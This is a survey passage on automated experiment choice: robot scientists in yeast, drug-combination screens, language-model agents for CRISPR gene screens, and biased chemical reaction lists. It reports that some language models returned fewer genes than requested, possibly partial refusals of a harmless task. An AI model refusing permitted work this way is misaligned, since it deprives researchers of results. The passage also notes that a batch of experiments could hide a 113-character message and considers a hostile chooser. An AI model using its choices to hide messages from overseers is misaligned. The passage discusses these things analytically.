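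Yeast is convenient for this work because biologists can obtain strains that each lack one of its roughly 6,000 genes. Removing a gene may remove an arrow. If the strain then fails to grow where normal yeast would, adding a chemical from later in the pathway can restore growth. In *Refining Metabolic Network Models in the Robot Scientist Project*, Craven (2009) gives the example of a strain without the gene YPR060C, which does not grow on the basic medium or with added chorismate but grows with added prephenate. This suggests that the missing gene makes the enzyme that turns chorismate into prephenate. Adding phenylpyruvate, which lies further along the pathway, does not restore growth because it leads only to phenylalanine, so the strain still lacks tyrosine.

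The program forms its hypotheses by *abduction*, which means reasoning from an observation to a possible explanation. If a strain does not grow, it may be unable to make tryptophan, perhaps because the missing gene encodes an enzyme in the pathway that produces it. Every hypothesis has the form "this gene encodes the enzyme for that reaction." The program then picks an experiment that should distinguish between the remaining hypotheses. The robot pipettes yeast and nutrients into a plate, and an instrument measures the growth. The program drops the hypotheses that predicted a different result and repeats the cycle with the rest. In 2004 a technician still had to carry the plates to and from the incubator.

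People decided in advance most of what the first robot could vary. Aberystwyth University's *Proof of Principle Experiments* describes a pathway with 16 genes and 22 metabolites. The robot received only the eight genes that gave strains unable to grow without help, and the nine metabolites that the laboratory could get, each at a single concentration. It could add one or two metabolites at a time, which gives 45 combinations per strain and 360 experiments in total. Allowing any mixture of the nine would have given 4,096 experiments. People also chose the measurement, which recorded only growth or no growth. The robot formed the hypotheses about each gene and chose which metabolites to add.

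The list of candidate experiments is combinatorial. Bryant, Muggleton and colleagues explain in *Combining Inductive Logic Programming, Active Learning and Robotics* that the user of the selection software must supply the program that generates the candidates. In each round the software took a random sample from that program, removed any experiments the robot had already run, and rated the rest. Because the experiments used harmless yeast and common nutrients, a bad choice could only waste time and money.

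### The cheapest route to an answer

It could waste a good deal of money, because the most expensive of the nine metabolites cost more than 900 times as much as the cheapest. The group therefore wanted the robot to minimise the expected total cost of reaching an answer, which is a different aim from getting the most information out of each experiment. King writes the ideal rule as a recurrence, a formula that refers to itself:

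V(H) = minₑ [ c(e) + Σₒ P(o | e, H) × V(Hₑ,ₒ) ]

H is the set of remaining hypotheses with their probabilities, V(H) is the expected cost of settling the question from there, and c(e) is the cost of experiment e. The sum adds up, over each possible outcome o, the expected cost of settling the hypotheses that would remain, weighted by the probability of o. V is zero once there is nothing left to distinguish.

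Suppose four hypotheses about a gene are equally likely. Experiment P costs 100 and shows whether the true hypothesis is one of the first two or one of the last two. Experiments Q, R and S cost 10 each and test the first, second and third hypotheses individually. P has the highest expected information gain, at 1 bit against 0.81 for each of the others, but it leaves two hypotheses that a further test must separate, which brings the total cost to 110. Running Q, R and S in turn until the true hypothesis is known costs 10 for the first test, another 10 three-quarters of the time, and a third 10 half of the time, or 22.5 on average. This takes slightly longer, averaging 2.25 rounds instead of 2.

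To compute V exactly, a program has to plan what it would do after every possible result. With 45 experiments and five rounds, a single gene has about 147 million possible sequences of experiments, even before counting the different results each could give. Finding the cheapest plan amounts to finding the cheapest decision tree, in which each experiment is a fork and each settled hypothesis is an endpoint. Bryant and colleagues note that this problem is NP-hard, so nobody knows a method that stays fast on every large case.

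The robot's software therefore looked one experiment ahead and estimated the rest. To the price of each candidate it added the average price of the other experiments, multiplied by a rough count of how many more it would need. The count for a set of hypotheses H is

J(H) = − Σ p(h) × ⌊log₂ p(h)⌋

This is Shannon entropy with each logarithm rounded down to a whole number, because the number of experiments must be whole. In the example, starting with Q leaves three hypotheses three-quarters of the time. If we rescale their probabilities to add up to one, J is 2. The other experiments cost 40 on average, so the estimate for Q is 10 + 0.75 × 40 × 2, or 70. The estimate for P is 110. The estimate for Q is far above its true cost of 22.5, but the rule still correctly chooses Q.

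### The 2004 comparison

In the first test, the robot had to rediscover what the eight genes did. Biologists already knew, so they could check its answers. The group compared the cost-weighted rule with choosing at random and with always choosing the cheapest experiment not yet run. Each strategy had at most five rounds, or about ten days, whereas running all 360 experiments would have taken more than 180 days.

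*Functional genomic hypothesis generation and experimentation by a robot scientist* (2004) reports, as its main result, that the cost-weighted rule cut costs threefold compared with cheapest-first and a hundredfold compared with random choice. King and colleagues plotted the accuracy of the hypotheses after each round and found that the rule was also significantly faster than both. These results held even though the robot's growth readings had about 25 percent noise, mostly because the equipment was not sterile and samples contaminated one another.

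The saving over random choice was even larger in the group's earlier computer simulations, where the cost-weighted rule spent five orders of magnitude less on chemicals to reach hypotheses that were about 88 percent accurate. Cheapest-first spent even less but took much longer to reach that accuracy. The cost-weighted rule therefore saved money over random choice in both settings, but its threefold saving over cheapest-first probably depends on the details of the task.

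The group also gave the task to nine graduate computer scientists and biologists. In the passage Craven quotes, the robot and the best of these people did not differ significantly in the number of rounds they needed to reach a given accuracy. Scientific American reported that the robot's overall costs were lower than the students' because it ran fewer experiments. Both statements can be true if the typical student needed more rounds than the best one. Because the sample was small and the group called these initial trials, the result supports about as much as "competitive with humans" and no stronger claim.

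No rule for choosing experiments could make up for the metabolites that the laboratory lacked. Without them, the experiments could at best narrow the answer to a group of two to four reactions for five of the eight genes. Two of these genes, TRP1 and TRP4, are responsible for neighbouring steps between anthranilate and indole on the way to tryptophan. The robot had anthranilate and indole, but none of the chemicals between them. A break at any of the three steps from anthranilate to indole gives the same pattern, in which indole rescues the strain and anthranilate does not. If the three reactions are equally likely, 1.58 bits of uncertainty remain even after the robot has run every experiment on its list.

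### Twelve new gene functions

In 2009 the group gave Adam a question that nobody had answered. Biologists believed that certain reactions take place in yeast but did not know which genes encode the enzymes responsible, which they call *orphan enzymes*. Adam's model now covered about 1,200 genes and 800 metabolites, too many for the purely logical method of forming hypotheses.

The *Supporting Online Material* for the group's results describes the replacement. Adam first looked for orphan reactions whose loss should affect growth. It then searched a database for genes that encode the same type of enzyme in other organisms, looked for yeast genes with similar sequences, and treated each close match as a hypothesis.

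The choice of experiments was simpler than in 2004. For each hypothesis, Adam listed the metabolites within two reactions of the orphan enzyme and used those that the laboratory had in stock. It grew normal yeast and the strain without the gene, each with and without the metabolite, and repeated each of the four combinations 24 times on a 96-well plate. If the hypothesis was right, the metabolite should affect the growth of the two strains differently. Adam now recorded whole growth curves, because biologists had already found most of the genes whose loss stops growth altogether. It made more than 6.6 million measurements.

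Adam tested 20 hypotheses about 13 orphan enzymes. Craven reports that 12 hypotheses with no previous evidence passed the usual statistical threshold of p < 0.05. This evidence was indirect, since growth depends on much more than one enzyme, so the group checked some of the conclusions by hand.

The most thorough check concerned an enzyme that fungi use to make the amino acid lysine. Biochemists had studied it since the 1950s without settling which genes encode it. Adam's database contained one known gene for the enzyme, from a rat, and the search found three similar genes in yeast. Growth tests with three metabolites were consistent with the hypothesis that each of the three genes encodes the enzyme. The researchers then purified the three proteins and showed that each one carries out the reaction in a test tube. They also built strains that lacked two of the genes. One pair of deletions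 killed the yeast, as expected if either gene can make up for the loss of the other. They concluded that two of the genes encode the enzyme and that the third probably does.

One of those three was already in the literature, so the test-tube work directly confirmed only two of the 12 new hypotheses. The other ten rest on growth differences. A review of the literature on all 20 genes found good earlier evidence for six of Adam's hypotheses, whose enzymes had seemed to be orphans only because the database was incomplete. These six served as an unplanned test of the method, and Adam was right about all of them, although its own evidence for one was weak.

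### What growth could not show

The same review found that Adam was probably wrong to conclude that the gene BCY1 encodes glutaminase, an enzyme that breaks down the amino acid glutamine. The evidence looked excellent, because all 11 metabolites that should have affected the strain did. But BCY1 encodes a protein that regulates other enzymes, and losing that protein might be enough to explain the growth. Adam's model did not include regulation, so the program could not generate this explanation. More growth tests of the same kind would probably have made Adam's conclusion look stronger even if it was wrong.

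A test of the purified protein would separate the two explanations, just as the antibody test separates those in the enzyme laboratory. But it was not among the experiments Adam could choose, so researchers had to select such tests themselves for the lysine genes.

Adam's experiments could not test some genes at all. If yeast cannot live without a gene, there is no living deletion strain to test. If a second gene can fully replace the first, deleting only one of them has no effect. Such redundancy is common, and 14 of the 20 genes that Adam studied have close relatives elsewhere in the genome. In the 2004 pathway, half of the 16 genes gave no strain usable in the yes-or-no growth test. Whole growth curves and strains with two deletions make it possible to test more genes, but people had to add both.

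Adam also could not have found where in the cell a protein sits, what shape it has or which other proteins it binds, unless these properties happened to affect growth in a way that could be interpreted using the model. A longer list of growth experiments would not have helped. In 2005 King and colleagues calculated that testing every pair of 500 metabolites on all 6,000 deletion strains would take 1.5 billion experiments, all of which would measure growth.

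The group itself raised the objection that Adam's discoveries were already implicit in the way people had set up the problem. It accepted that the new knowledge was modest but denied that it was trivial, citing the decades of work on the lysine enzyme. That reply seems fair, because people had decided what an answer would look like but did not know which genes would fit.

### Eve with language models

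King's second robot, Eve, was built for drug discovery and chose compounds and test conditions. On 30 September 2026 Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden announced that Eve now worked with large language models and automated reasoning. The announcement, *AI scientist autonomously generates and validates new biological discoveries* (Wik, 2026), describes a system that identifies biological questions, recommends experiments and evaluates the results. *Agentic AI integrated with scientific knowledge* (Brunnsåker, Gower and colleagues, 2026) gives the details.

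The hypotheses come from a logic program and a statistical model, not from the language models. The logic program searched about 60,000 recorded facts about yeast and found 735 patterns, such as "strains with reduced resistance to lithium". The statistical model then linked these patterns to the amounts of amino acids measured inside thousands of deletion strains, which produced 1,933 hypotheses. For example, strains that tolerate lithium poorly tend to contain little arginine, so adding arginine might restore their tolerance. For each amino acid, the system chose the hypothesis with the greatest statistical weight. It did not calculate which experiment would be most informative, and Brunnsåker and colleagues say that a larger version would need to.

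The next step uses the language model, OpenAI's GPT-4o. One agent receives the hypothesis, the standard protocols and the laboratory's limits, and writes several versions of an experimental plan. A second agent picks the best version, partly based on safety. A person then reviews the chosen plan for safety. A third agent turns the plan into a machine-readable file, and software checks the file before the robots run the experiment. The table compares who made each choice in the three systems.

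| Choice | First robot, 2004 | Adam, 2009 | Eve, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type of question | People | People | People |
| Hypotheses | Machine | Machine | Machine |
| Yeast strains | People supplied eight | Machine, from a library of thousands | People supplied one |
| Added chemicals | Machine, from nine | Machine, from those in stock | Machine, from those in stock |
| Experimental plan | Software, with fixed doses | Software, with a standard design | Language models, within set protocols |
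| Measurement | People: growth or no growth | People: growth curves | People: growth curves and the chemicals inside the cells |

The main task that moved to the machine was writing the plan, including choosing the doses. People again chose the strain, and they also fixed the growing time at 20 hours and kept only facts that their equipment could test. Brunnsåker and colleagues say that the system needs no intellectual input from people "beyond defining the framework's scope and limitations", but those choices largely determine which discoveries are possible.

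The system tested nine hypotheses, one of them with data it already had. In three cases the added nutrient changed the yeast's resistance in the predicted direction, and a control nutrient did not have the same effect:

- Arginine made caffeine more toxic. Growth fell by a further 19 percent for each millimolar of arginine (a unit of concentration), beyond what the two substances did separately.
- Glutamate made yeast more sensitive to spermine, a compound that cells also make themselves, by 4.6 percent per millimolar.
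- Aminoadipate partly protected yeast from formic acid, by about 7 percent per millimolar. Both substances are highly toxic to yeast on their own, which makes the size of the effect harder to interpret.

In a fourth case, lysine protected yeast from the stress of a strong sugar solution, although the hypothesis predicted the opposite. In the other five, the effects were unclear or also appeared with the control nutrient.

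Glutamate reduced growth in the presence of spermine, as the hypothesis predicted. But Eve's mass spectrometer, which identifies chemicals by the mass of their molecules, showed that the amount of glutamate inside the cells had not clearly risen. The hypothesis had therefore predicted the right effect, but probably for the wrong reason. Brunnsåker and colleagues suspect that a substance the cells make from glutamate slowed their growth. Without the new measurement, Adam would have recorded the reduced growth and counted the hypothesis as confirmed. Only the result for arginine and caffeine matched its hypothesis at every step.

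The aminoadipate finding also depended on the mass spectrometer. After an earlier experiment with formic acid, a statistical model ranked the chemicals inside the cells by how well they predicted resistance. The system then tested the highest-ranked chemical the laboratory had in stock. Any higher-ranked chemical that was not in stock went untested, as the chemicals between anthranilate and indole had in 2004.

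The language models' contribution to the discoveries is less clear. Brunnsåker and colleagues write that hand-written rules could have replaced the models in some steps, though this would have taken more development time. The models also proposed biological mechanisms, but the project made little use of these. When hypotheses combined several conditions, the models sometimes got the direction of an effect wrong. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and the researchers expect that newer models might do better.

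Human safety review remains the main check on what the language models write. Brunnsåker and colleagues think additional agents could eventually do this review by consulting chemical safety databases, though they call this an open area of research. In Wik's article, King says human scientists are still essential for setting research priorities, judging the wider significance of results and overseeing ethics.

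## Drug combinations and gene screens chosen from long lists

The first robot scientist chose among 360 experiments, which came from eight yeast strains and nine metabolites. Laboratories looking for cancer treatments build much longer lists in the same way. They test drugs in pairs, because two drugs together may kill cancer cells that survive either one alone. People list the drugs, a few doses and the cell lines (cancer cells that keep growing in the laboratory), and a program combines them.

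### From 206 drugs to a million experiments

BATCHIE (Bayesian Active Treatment Combination Hunting via Iterative Experimentation) chooses experiments from such a list. Christopher Tosh, Wesley Tansey and colleagues published it in 2025 and used it to screen 206 drugs on 16 cell lines from childhood cancers. The drugs form 21,115 pairs, so testing each pair once on every cell line would take 337,840 experiments. Testing every combination of k doses of each drug would multiply this number by k².

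| Doses of each drug | Versions of each pair | Possible experiments |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 337,840 |
| 2 | 4 | 1,351,360 |
| 7 | 49 | 16,554,160 |

People write only 224 items (206 drugs, 16 cell lines and two dose levels) to define more than a million experiments that each combine two drugs. A 207th drug would form 206 new pairs, each of which could be tested in 16 cell lines at four dose combinations, so leaving it out excludes 13,184 experiments.

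Other groups have kept their lists manageable by deciding in advance which drug pairs to test. *Large-scale pan-cancer cell line screening identifies actionable and effective drug combinations* reports tests of 109 of the 666 possible pairs of 37 drugs. The researchers focused on certain biological pathways and used seven doses of each drug on up to 755 cell lines. *A landscape of response to drug combinations in non-small cell lung cancer* describes a screen that combined each of 21 "anchor" drugs with 242 others. It used one dose of the anchor and five doses of the other drug on 81 cell lines. That comes to about two million experiments, but no two of the 242 drugs were tested together.

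BATCHIE can choose from every possible drug pair. It uses the results so far to pick a batch of experiments, then updates its predictions when the new results come in. According to the National Cancer Institute's *Machine Learning Model “BATCHIE” Helps Discover Effective Drug Combinations*, it would have saved hundreds of thousands of experiments on existing data sets. In the new screen, the group ran about 4 percent of the possible experiments, which would be about 54,000 on the two-dose count. The institute reports that the group found potent combinations for Ewing sarcoma, a cancer of bone and soft tissue that mostly affects young people. The screen used cultured cells, so it could not show whether a combination is safe for patients.

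### Choosing a whole batch

A method that Tosh, Tec and Tansey (2022), in *Targeted Active Learning for Probabilistic Models*, had published earlier shows how a program can score experiments with a particular aim in mind. The program draws many versions of its model that fit the results so far. The scientist defines a distance d between any two versions, from 0 to 1, which counts only the differences that matter for the study. The score of an experiment x is then

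s(x) = average of [ d(θ, θ′) × p(y | x, θ) × p(y | x, θ′) × noise correction ]

Here θ and θ′ are two versions of the model, and y is a simulated result. The score is low when versions that differ in important ways rarely predict the same result, so the program runs the experiment with the lowest score.

Suppose two equally likely versions of the model differ on which drug pair works best, so that d = 1 between them. An experiment scores 0.09 if the first version predicts a 90 percent chance that the cells die and the second predicts 10 percent. An experiment scores at least 0.5 if both versions make the same prediction, however noisy the result, because it cannot distinguish between them.

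Expected information gain would also give high scores to experiments that separate versions differing only in some irrelevant detail. In simulations by Tosh and colleagues, the targeted score consistently did better than expected information gain. On real cancer drug data, the targeted score accurately identified drugs that work well at tolerable doses after 10 percent of the experiments.

The experiments that score best individually may not make the best batch, because they may all test the same two drugs on similar cell lines. Their results would then largely repeat one another, as two runs of experiment B did in the enzyme laboratory. In a conference abstract, Tosh, Ibanez Sanchez and colleagues say that BATCHIE instead designs each batch to be as useful as possible as a whole. They also gave its models more than two million drug-test results from about two dozen published studies to start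 from.

No program can compare every possible batch. The number of ways to choose B experiments from a list of N is

C(N, B) = N! / (B! × (N − B)!)

There are 21,115 drug pairs to choose from on one cell line at one dose. Three of them can be chosen in about 1.6 trillion ways, and the number of ways to choose 100 has 275 digits. The choice of a batch of 100 can therefore encode about 911 bits, compared with 14 for a single pair. At eight bits per character, 911 bits are enough to hide a 113-character message.

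The number of possible batches is a much less useful guide to physical harm. If each pair of drugs acts on a separate set of cells, the harm from a batch is at most the sum of the harm from its experiments. A hostile chooser could fill all 100 places with harmful experiments instead of just one place, but could not make two harmless experiments dangerous by putting them on the same plate.

### A nearly complete list of genes

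People choose which drugs go on the drug list. Gene screens depend less on personal judgment, because biologists have catalogued the roughly 20,000 human genes that encode proteins. With CRISPR, a technique for editing or silencing chosen genes, they can disrupt each gene in separate cells and measure what changes. A gene is a *hit* if disrupting it has the effect they are looking for, such as making immune cells produce more of a signalling protein. Hits can help identify drug targets.

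Testing every gene is expensive, especially when the cells are hard to obtain or the measurement is slow. *GeneDisco* (Mehrjou, Soleymani and colleagues, 2021) therefore provides a benchmark for programs that choose which genes to test first. It uses results from four completed genome-wide screens. A program chooses a batch of genes, the benchmark returns their recorded results, and the program retrains its model before choosing again. The benchmark measures how well the model predicts the results for other genes and what share of the hits the program has found.

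The program needs a description of an untested gene to predict its effect. GeneDisco offers three kinds, based on how much 808 cancer cell lines depend on the gene, which other proteins its protein interacts with, and how much of its protein various cancer cells contain. If disrupting one gene produces a hit, genes with similar descriptions become better candidates.

Requiring a description of every gene can shrink even a full catalogue. *BioBO (2025)*, a later study of the same task, compares five kinds of description. To make the comparison fair, it keeps only the 10,556 genes that have all five, about half the catalogue. It leaves out the rest because other laboratories' data on them were incomplete, not because of a scientist's preferences.

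### A language model that names genes

In *BioDiscoveryAgent*, Roohani, Lee and colleagues (2024) replaced the specially trained model with a general language model. In one task, they prompted the model to find genes that regulate interleukin-2, an immune signalling protein, by choosing from 18,939 genes, 128 at a time. The model writes a reflection on earlier results, a short research plan and a list of genes. The program adds the new results to the next prompt and repeats the process, usually for five rounds.

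The prompt does not initially include the 18,939 names. The model generates gene names from what it learned in training, and software then checks them against the list. If a name is invalid or the laboratory has already tested that gene, the software prompts the model to choose again. After several failures, it gives the model a summary of the remaining genes that covers a broad range of biological functions. This keeps invented genes from becoming experiments. The software checks only the gene names, so the model's reflection and plan, which the scientist also reads, can contain anything.

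Roohani and colleagues tested nine language models on recorded results from six screens. The table shows the percentage of all hits found after five rounds. The agent in the table uses Claude 3.5 Sonnet without extra tools, and the third column shows the best result among eight conventional machine-learning methods on each screen.

| What the screen measured | Random choice | Best conventional method | BioDiscoveryAgent |
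|---|---|---|---|
| Interferon-gamma in T cells | 3.7 | 8.8 | 9.5 |
| Interleukin-2 in T cells | 3.1 | 10.2 | 10.4 |
| Growth of engineered T cells | 3.3 | 6.9 | 13.0 |
| Choline recycling in pancreatic cells | 16.0 | 29.4 | 32.6 |
| T cells' resistance to a signal found in tumours | 3.6 | 4.7 | 4.2 |
| Tau protein in neurons | 3.4 | 6.1 | 6.6 |

Roohani and colleagues report an average improvement of 21 percent over the best conventional method. Most of that comes from the screen of engineered T cells, where the agent found 88 percent more hits. On the other five screens the difference was small, ranging from 11 percent fewer hits to 11 percent more. The comparison is demanding, since nobody knows in advance which of the eight methods will do best. The engineered T cell screen was also unpublished, so the model could not have memorised its results.

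Some genes are hits in almost any screen because cells die or grow poorly without them. When Roohani and colleagues excluded these genes, the agent's average advantage rose to 46 percent. The advantage was greatest in the early rounds, when the conventional methods had few results to learn from and the language model could already draw on the biological literature.

When researchers disrupt two genes at once, the catalogue again becomes a list of combinations, with about 179 million possible pairs from 18,939 genes. Roohani and colleagues used an earlier screen of 100,576 pairs, about as many as 450 genes can form, so researchers had already chosen a small part of the catalogue to include. The agent chose 32 pairs in each of five rounds and found 40 hits on average, compared with 16 for random choice. *Active Learning for Efficient Discovery of Optimal Combinatorial Perturbations* instead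 uses the effects of single genes to predict those of pairs. With small training sets, its predictions were up to 40 percent better than those of existing models.

### Do the results change the choices?

An agent that picks good genes may be learning from each round, or it may be following a ranking it could have written before seeing any results. Gupta, Hartford and Liu (2025), in *LLMs for Bayesian Optimization in Scientific Domains*, tested this by shuffling the results before showing them to the model. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the agent found an average of 59.4 hits on the interleukin-2 screen with true results and 57.6 with shuffled ones. On the tau screen, it found slightly more with shuffled results.

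Gupta and colleagues also compared the agent with two standard statistical methods. At least one of these methods beat the agent on most screens, but the agent was using small open models with seven or eight billion parameters in this comparison. Gupta and colleagues could not reproduce some of the original figures. On the tau screen they found 31.6 hits with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, about half the reported number, and they suspected that the company had updated the model.

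Roohani and colleagues had run a longer test, with 30 rounds of 32 genes, and reached a different conclusion. An agent that saw both the goal and the results did best. One that saw only the results started badly but overtook one that saw only the goal. The disagreement may be partly because five large rounds give a model few chances to adjust its choices.

Edwards, De Brouwer and colleagues (2026), at the biotechnology company Genentech, returned to the question in *Biology-in-the-loop* with newer models and far more data. They collected 1,389 completed CRISPR screens and used 1,349 for training and 20 later ones for testing. Each test had ten rounds of 100 genes. For comparison, they hid the results instead of shuffling them, and showed the model only which genes it had already chosen. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro found 22.9 percent of the hits without results and 24.6 percent with them. The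 other language models they tested this way also did somewhat better with results. Current models therefore learn from the experiments, but most of their success comes from prior knowledge.

To make better use of the results, Edwards and colleagues trained a small specialised model, AssayFormer, on the 1,349 older screens. It takes a description of the screen and the results so far, and scores every gene in a fixed catalogue of 21,147, which it cannot add to. It then picks the 100 highest-scoring genes not yet tested. During training, it was rewarded for each hit beyond those a version without access to the results would have found.

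In one test screen, AssayFormer had found 24 hits among the first 300 genes. Its next batch contained 11 hits when it could use those results and seven when it could not. In the best system, AssayLoop, a language model chooses the genes for the first three rounds and AssayFormer chooses them for the other seven. The table shows the average share of hits that each method found after testing about 5 percent of the genes.

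| Method | Hits found (percent) |
|---|---|
| Random choice | 4.9 |
| BioBO, which learns only from the current screen | 12.2 |
| Genes that were most often hits in past screens | 14.9 |
| AssayFormer alone | 23.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro alone | 24.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol alone | 25.2 |
| AssayLoop, starting with Gemini 3.1 Pro | 27.7 |

These figures probably overstate how well the language models perform. Edwards and colleagues included only test screens for which the best language model in an earlier evaluation could predict some of the hits. The screens also come from papers published in 2022 and 2023, which may have been in the training data of models released in 2026. Like the earlier studies, this one replayed completed screens, so the systems have not yet chosen genes for a live experiment.

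The benchmark treats names outside the list differently from BioDiscoveryAgent. It does not ask the model to try again, but counts each invented gene as a wasted test. The main score, called the enrichment factor, is

EF = hits found / [ (genes in the screen + invented genes + unfilled places) × share of hits in the screen ]

The formula lowers a model's score for naming genes that do not exist, but not for naming real genes that the original laboratory did not measure. Suppose 2 percent of the genes in a screen are hits, and a model fills 1,000 places with 900 genes from the screen, 50 real genes that were not measured and 50 names that do not exist. If it finds 90 hits, its score is 90 / (950 × 0.02), or 4.7, because the 50 unmeasured genes are left out of the calculation. If all 100 names from outside the screen had been real genes, the score would have been 5.

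Claude Opus 4.8 and Kimi K2.6 often returned fewer than the 100 genes requested, and Edwards and colleagues suggest that the models' safety training in biology may be responsible. If so, the short lists were partial refusals of a harmless task, which people could detect only because the benchmark counts unfilled places.

*Principia* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2026), a newer system, has the language model compare similar candidates and write down why their results might differ. It then combines these explanations into general principles, which it uses to choose the next candidates and revises when new results arrive. Across tasks that included choosing genes, proteins and molecules, this method did better than relying on the model's existing knowledge or on summaries of past results.

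### What a complete catalogue leaves out

A complete catalogue ensures that no gene is left out because a scientist failed to think of it. But a program that tests only 5 percent of the genes still leaves out the rest, and its own biases affect which ones. Edwards and colleagues measured how widely each method's choices spread across known biological pathways. Within a screen, Gemini's choices covered the equivalent of 35 equally represented groups of pathways, compared with 57 for random choice and 47 for AssayLoop. Models from different companies had similar biases. They chose genes involved in processing RNA and proteins disproportionately often and tended to pass over those involved in development. Switching to another company's model would therefore do little to correct the bias.

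Other omissions remain even if the laboratory tests every gene. Each experiment in the interleukin-2 screen reduces the activity of one gene in T cells and measures one protein. The screen may miss a gene whose work another gene can take over, as Adam's growth tests did. It may also miss a gene that matters only when it is unusually active. To find such a gene, a laboratory would need a version of CRISPR that switches genes on. The screen also doesn't show what the same gene does in a neuron.

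Mehrjou and colleagues estimate that biologists could study thousands of cell types and states and take tens of thousands of different measurements. For 20,000 genes, even 1,000 cell types and 10,000 measurements would give 200 billion possible experiments. A screen of every gene in one cell type with one measurement covers one ten-millionth of them. BioDiscoveryAgent chooses only among the experiments in one such screen, because the researcher who writes the prompt has already chosen the cells and the measurement.

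The same uniformity makes a long gene list easier to check for safety than its length suggests. Five of the 20 test screens that Edwards and colleagues used concern infections. The most obvious hazard in such a screen is the virus, which people chose and which is present whichever gene the program picks. A reviewer can assess the virus, the cells and the editing procedure once instead of reading 20,000 entries. The reviewer can then look more closely at the few genes whose disruption might make the infected cells more dangerous to handle.

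## What chemists leave off their lists of reactions

A gene screen can start from a nearly complete catalogue of genes, but chemists have no such catalogue of the chemicals that might be worth trying in a reaction. Suppliers sell far more chemicals than any laboratory could test, so chemists write a short list, usually of ones that have worked before. In *Anthropogenic biases in chemical reaction data hinder exploratory inorganic synthesis*, Jia, Lynch and colleagues (2019) measured how uneven these choices are for one class of crystals, then ran reactions that chemists would normally have skipped.

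### Seventy popular amines

The crystals are metal oxides that form around an *amine*, a kind of organic molecule that contains nitrogen. To make them, a chemist heats the amine with a metal salt and water in a sealed pressure vessel. Changing the amine changes the crystal's structure and properties, so anyone looking for new materials has good reason to try as many amines as possible.

Chemists have made most of these compounds with a small share of the amines they have used. The Cambridge Structural Database, where publishers require chemists to deposit new crystal structures, held 5,010 of the compounds, made with 415 different amines. Just 70 of those amines appeared in 79 percent of the structures.

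There could be good reasons for this. Popular amines might be cheaper or easier to buy, so Jia and colleagues picked 55 commercially available amines: 27 popular ones, 16 unpopular ones and 12 that did not appear in the database. Prices did not differ significantly between the groups. Popular amines might also form crystals more readily. To test this, they generated about ten random reactions for each amine, 548 in total, all aimed at making vanadium borates, one family within the class. A program chose the acidity (pH) and the amount of amine at random, with values near the published recipe most likely. The students who ran the reactions and scored the crystals did not know which amines were popular.

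A reaction counted as a success if it gave a single crystal large enough for X-ray analysis. At least one reaction succeeded for 17 of the 27 popular amines (63 percent) and for 21 of the 28 others (75 percent). With so few amines, a difference of that size could easily be due to chance, and the 95 percent range runs roughly from a 12-point advantage for the popular amines to a 36-point advantage for the others. The experiment therefore rules out a large advantage for the popular amines but not a small one.

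A laboratory that listed only the 27 popular amines would have obtained crystals with 17 of them. Adding the other 28 amines raises the total to 38. The program chose conditions in the same random way for both groups, so the gain came from the longer list rather than from better choices. The added amines were about as likely to give crystals as the popular ones.

Chemists' choice of conditions was just as narrow. The group's notebooks recorded 557 vanadium borate reactions that three students ran over three years. Almost all were at pH 8, the value in the first published report. The random reactions succeeded more often at higher pH, but could succeed over a wide range of pH values.

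### Training a model on random reactions

A narrow list also limits what a model can learn from the results. Jia and colleagues trained one set of models on reactions from the notebooks and another on random reactions. Both datasets covered the same 37 amines, so they differed only in the reaction conditions. The group then tested the best model from each set on 110 new random reactions with 11 amines that were in neither training dataset. Forty-one of these reactions succeeded.

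| | Trained on chemists' reactions | Trained on random reactions |
|---|---|---|
| Training reactions | 467 | 370 |
| Correct predictions | 69% | 79% |
| Chance of ranking a success above a failure | 0.64 | 0.80 |
| Successes it predicted | 19 of 41 | 35 of 41 |

The model trained on chemists' reactions was only slightly more accurate than a model that always predicted failure, which would have been right 63 percent of the time. It disagreed with the other trained model about 23 reactions, predicting failure each time, and 16 of them succeeded. Seven of the 11 amines gave at least one good crystal, but the model missed the successful reactions for two of the seven, so a laboratory relying on its predictions would not have found those two compounds.

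The test somewhat favoured the model trained on random reactions, because the test reactions were also random. In a second, less one-sided test, the group ran 100 reactions that one model predicted would work and the other did not. Both models made such predictions for two amines, and the model trained on chemists' reactions did better, with 16 successes out of 20 against 12 out of 20. For six other amines, only the model trained on random reactions made such predictions, and at least one reaction worked for each amine. The chemists' data were a good guide to part of the range of reactions, but the model trained on them ruled out too much of the rest.

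*Behind the Paper*, the group's commentary on the work, suggests that the advantage of machine learning may lie more in consistency than in superhuman prediction. A program is less likely to get stuck in human habits, as long as it does not learn them from its training data.

All these experiments concern vanadium borates, made at one temperature with fixed amounts of metal. They measure whether a crystal forms, not whether it is useful. In other fields, a popular choice may deserve its popularity. Jia and colleagues cite polyethylene glycol, an additive that helps proteins crystallise. It appears in 36 percent of entries in the main database of protein structures, but its true success rate is 59 percent, so protein chemists may be using it too little.

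Biased records are common elsewhere. *When Yield Prediction Does Not Yield Prediction* also reports biases in the published choices for more than 62,000 Buchwald–Hartwig couplings, which drug chemists use to join nitrogen to carbon rings. But a biased record does not show that the neglected options would have worked. Somebody has to run them to find out, as Jia and colleagues did. Published data can rarely answer this question because, as the review *Organic Chemistry as a Catalyst for AI Innovation* points out, reaction databases systematically leave out failed attempts. The review adds that the usual estimates of a model's uncertainty cannot detect when a prediction is unreliable because the data lack failed reactions.

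### From a million reactions to 1,728

Most chemists who use automated experiment choice want a better yield, the share of the starting material that becomes the desired product. They list possible catalysts, solvents, temperatures and other conditions, and an algorithm searches the combinations. As with pairs of drugs, the number of combinations grows quickly as the lists get longer. The best-known early comparison with human chemists is *Bayesian reaction optimization as a tool for chemical synthesis* (Shields, Stevens and colleagues, 2021), from Princeton University and the drug company Bristol-Myers Squibb. It used a palladium-catalysed reaction that is a key step in making one of the company's drug candidates.

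Their supplementary notes describe how they wrote the list. They estimated that they could reasonably cover what the company had in stock and what its equipment could handle with about 100 ligands (molecules that attach to the palladium and tune its behaviour), ten bases, ten solvents, ten temperatures and ten concentrations, which gives a million reactions. They then used intuition and earlier studies to narrow the choices to four bases, four solvents, three temperatures and three concentrations. With the 70 suitable ligands in the company's library, that left 10,080 reactions, still too many to run.

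To shorten the list of 70 ligands, the chemists used a program to sort them into nine groups by chemical similarity, then picked 12 from across the groups. They left out every *bidentate* ligand, which binds the metal at two points, because the accepted mechanism suggests that the metal needs a free site. They call this a simplifying assumption, and it was a bold one, since the commercial process for the drug candidate had used a bidentate ligand. That ligand works only after one of its two binding points has been oxidized. The 26 items on the final list combine into 1,728 reactions.

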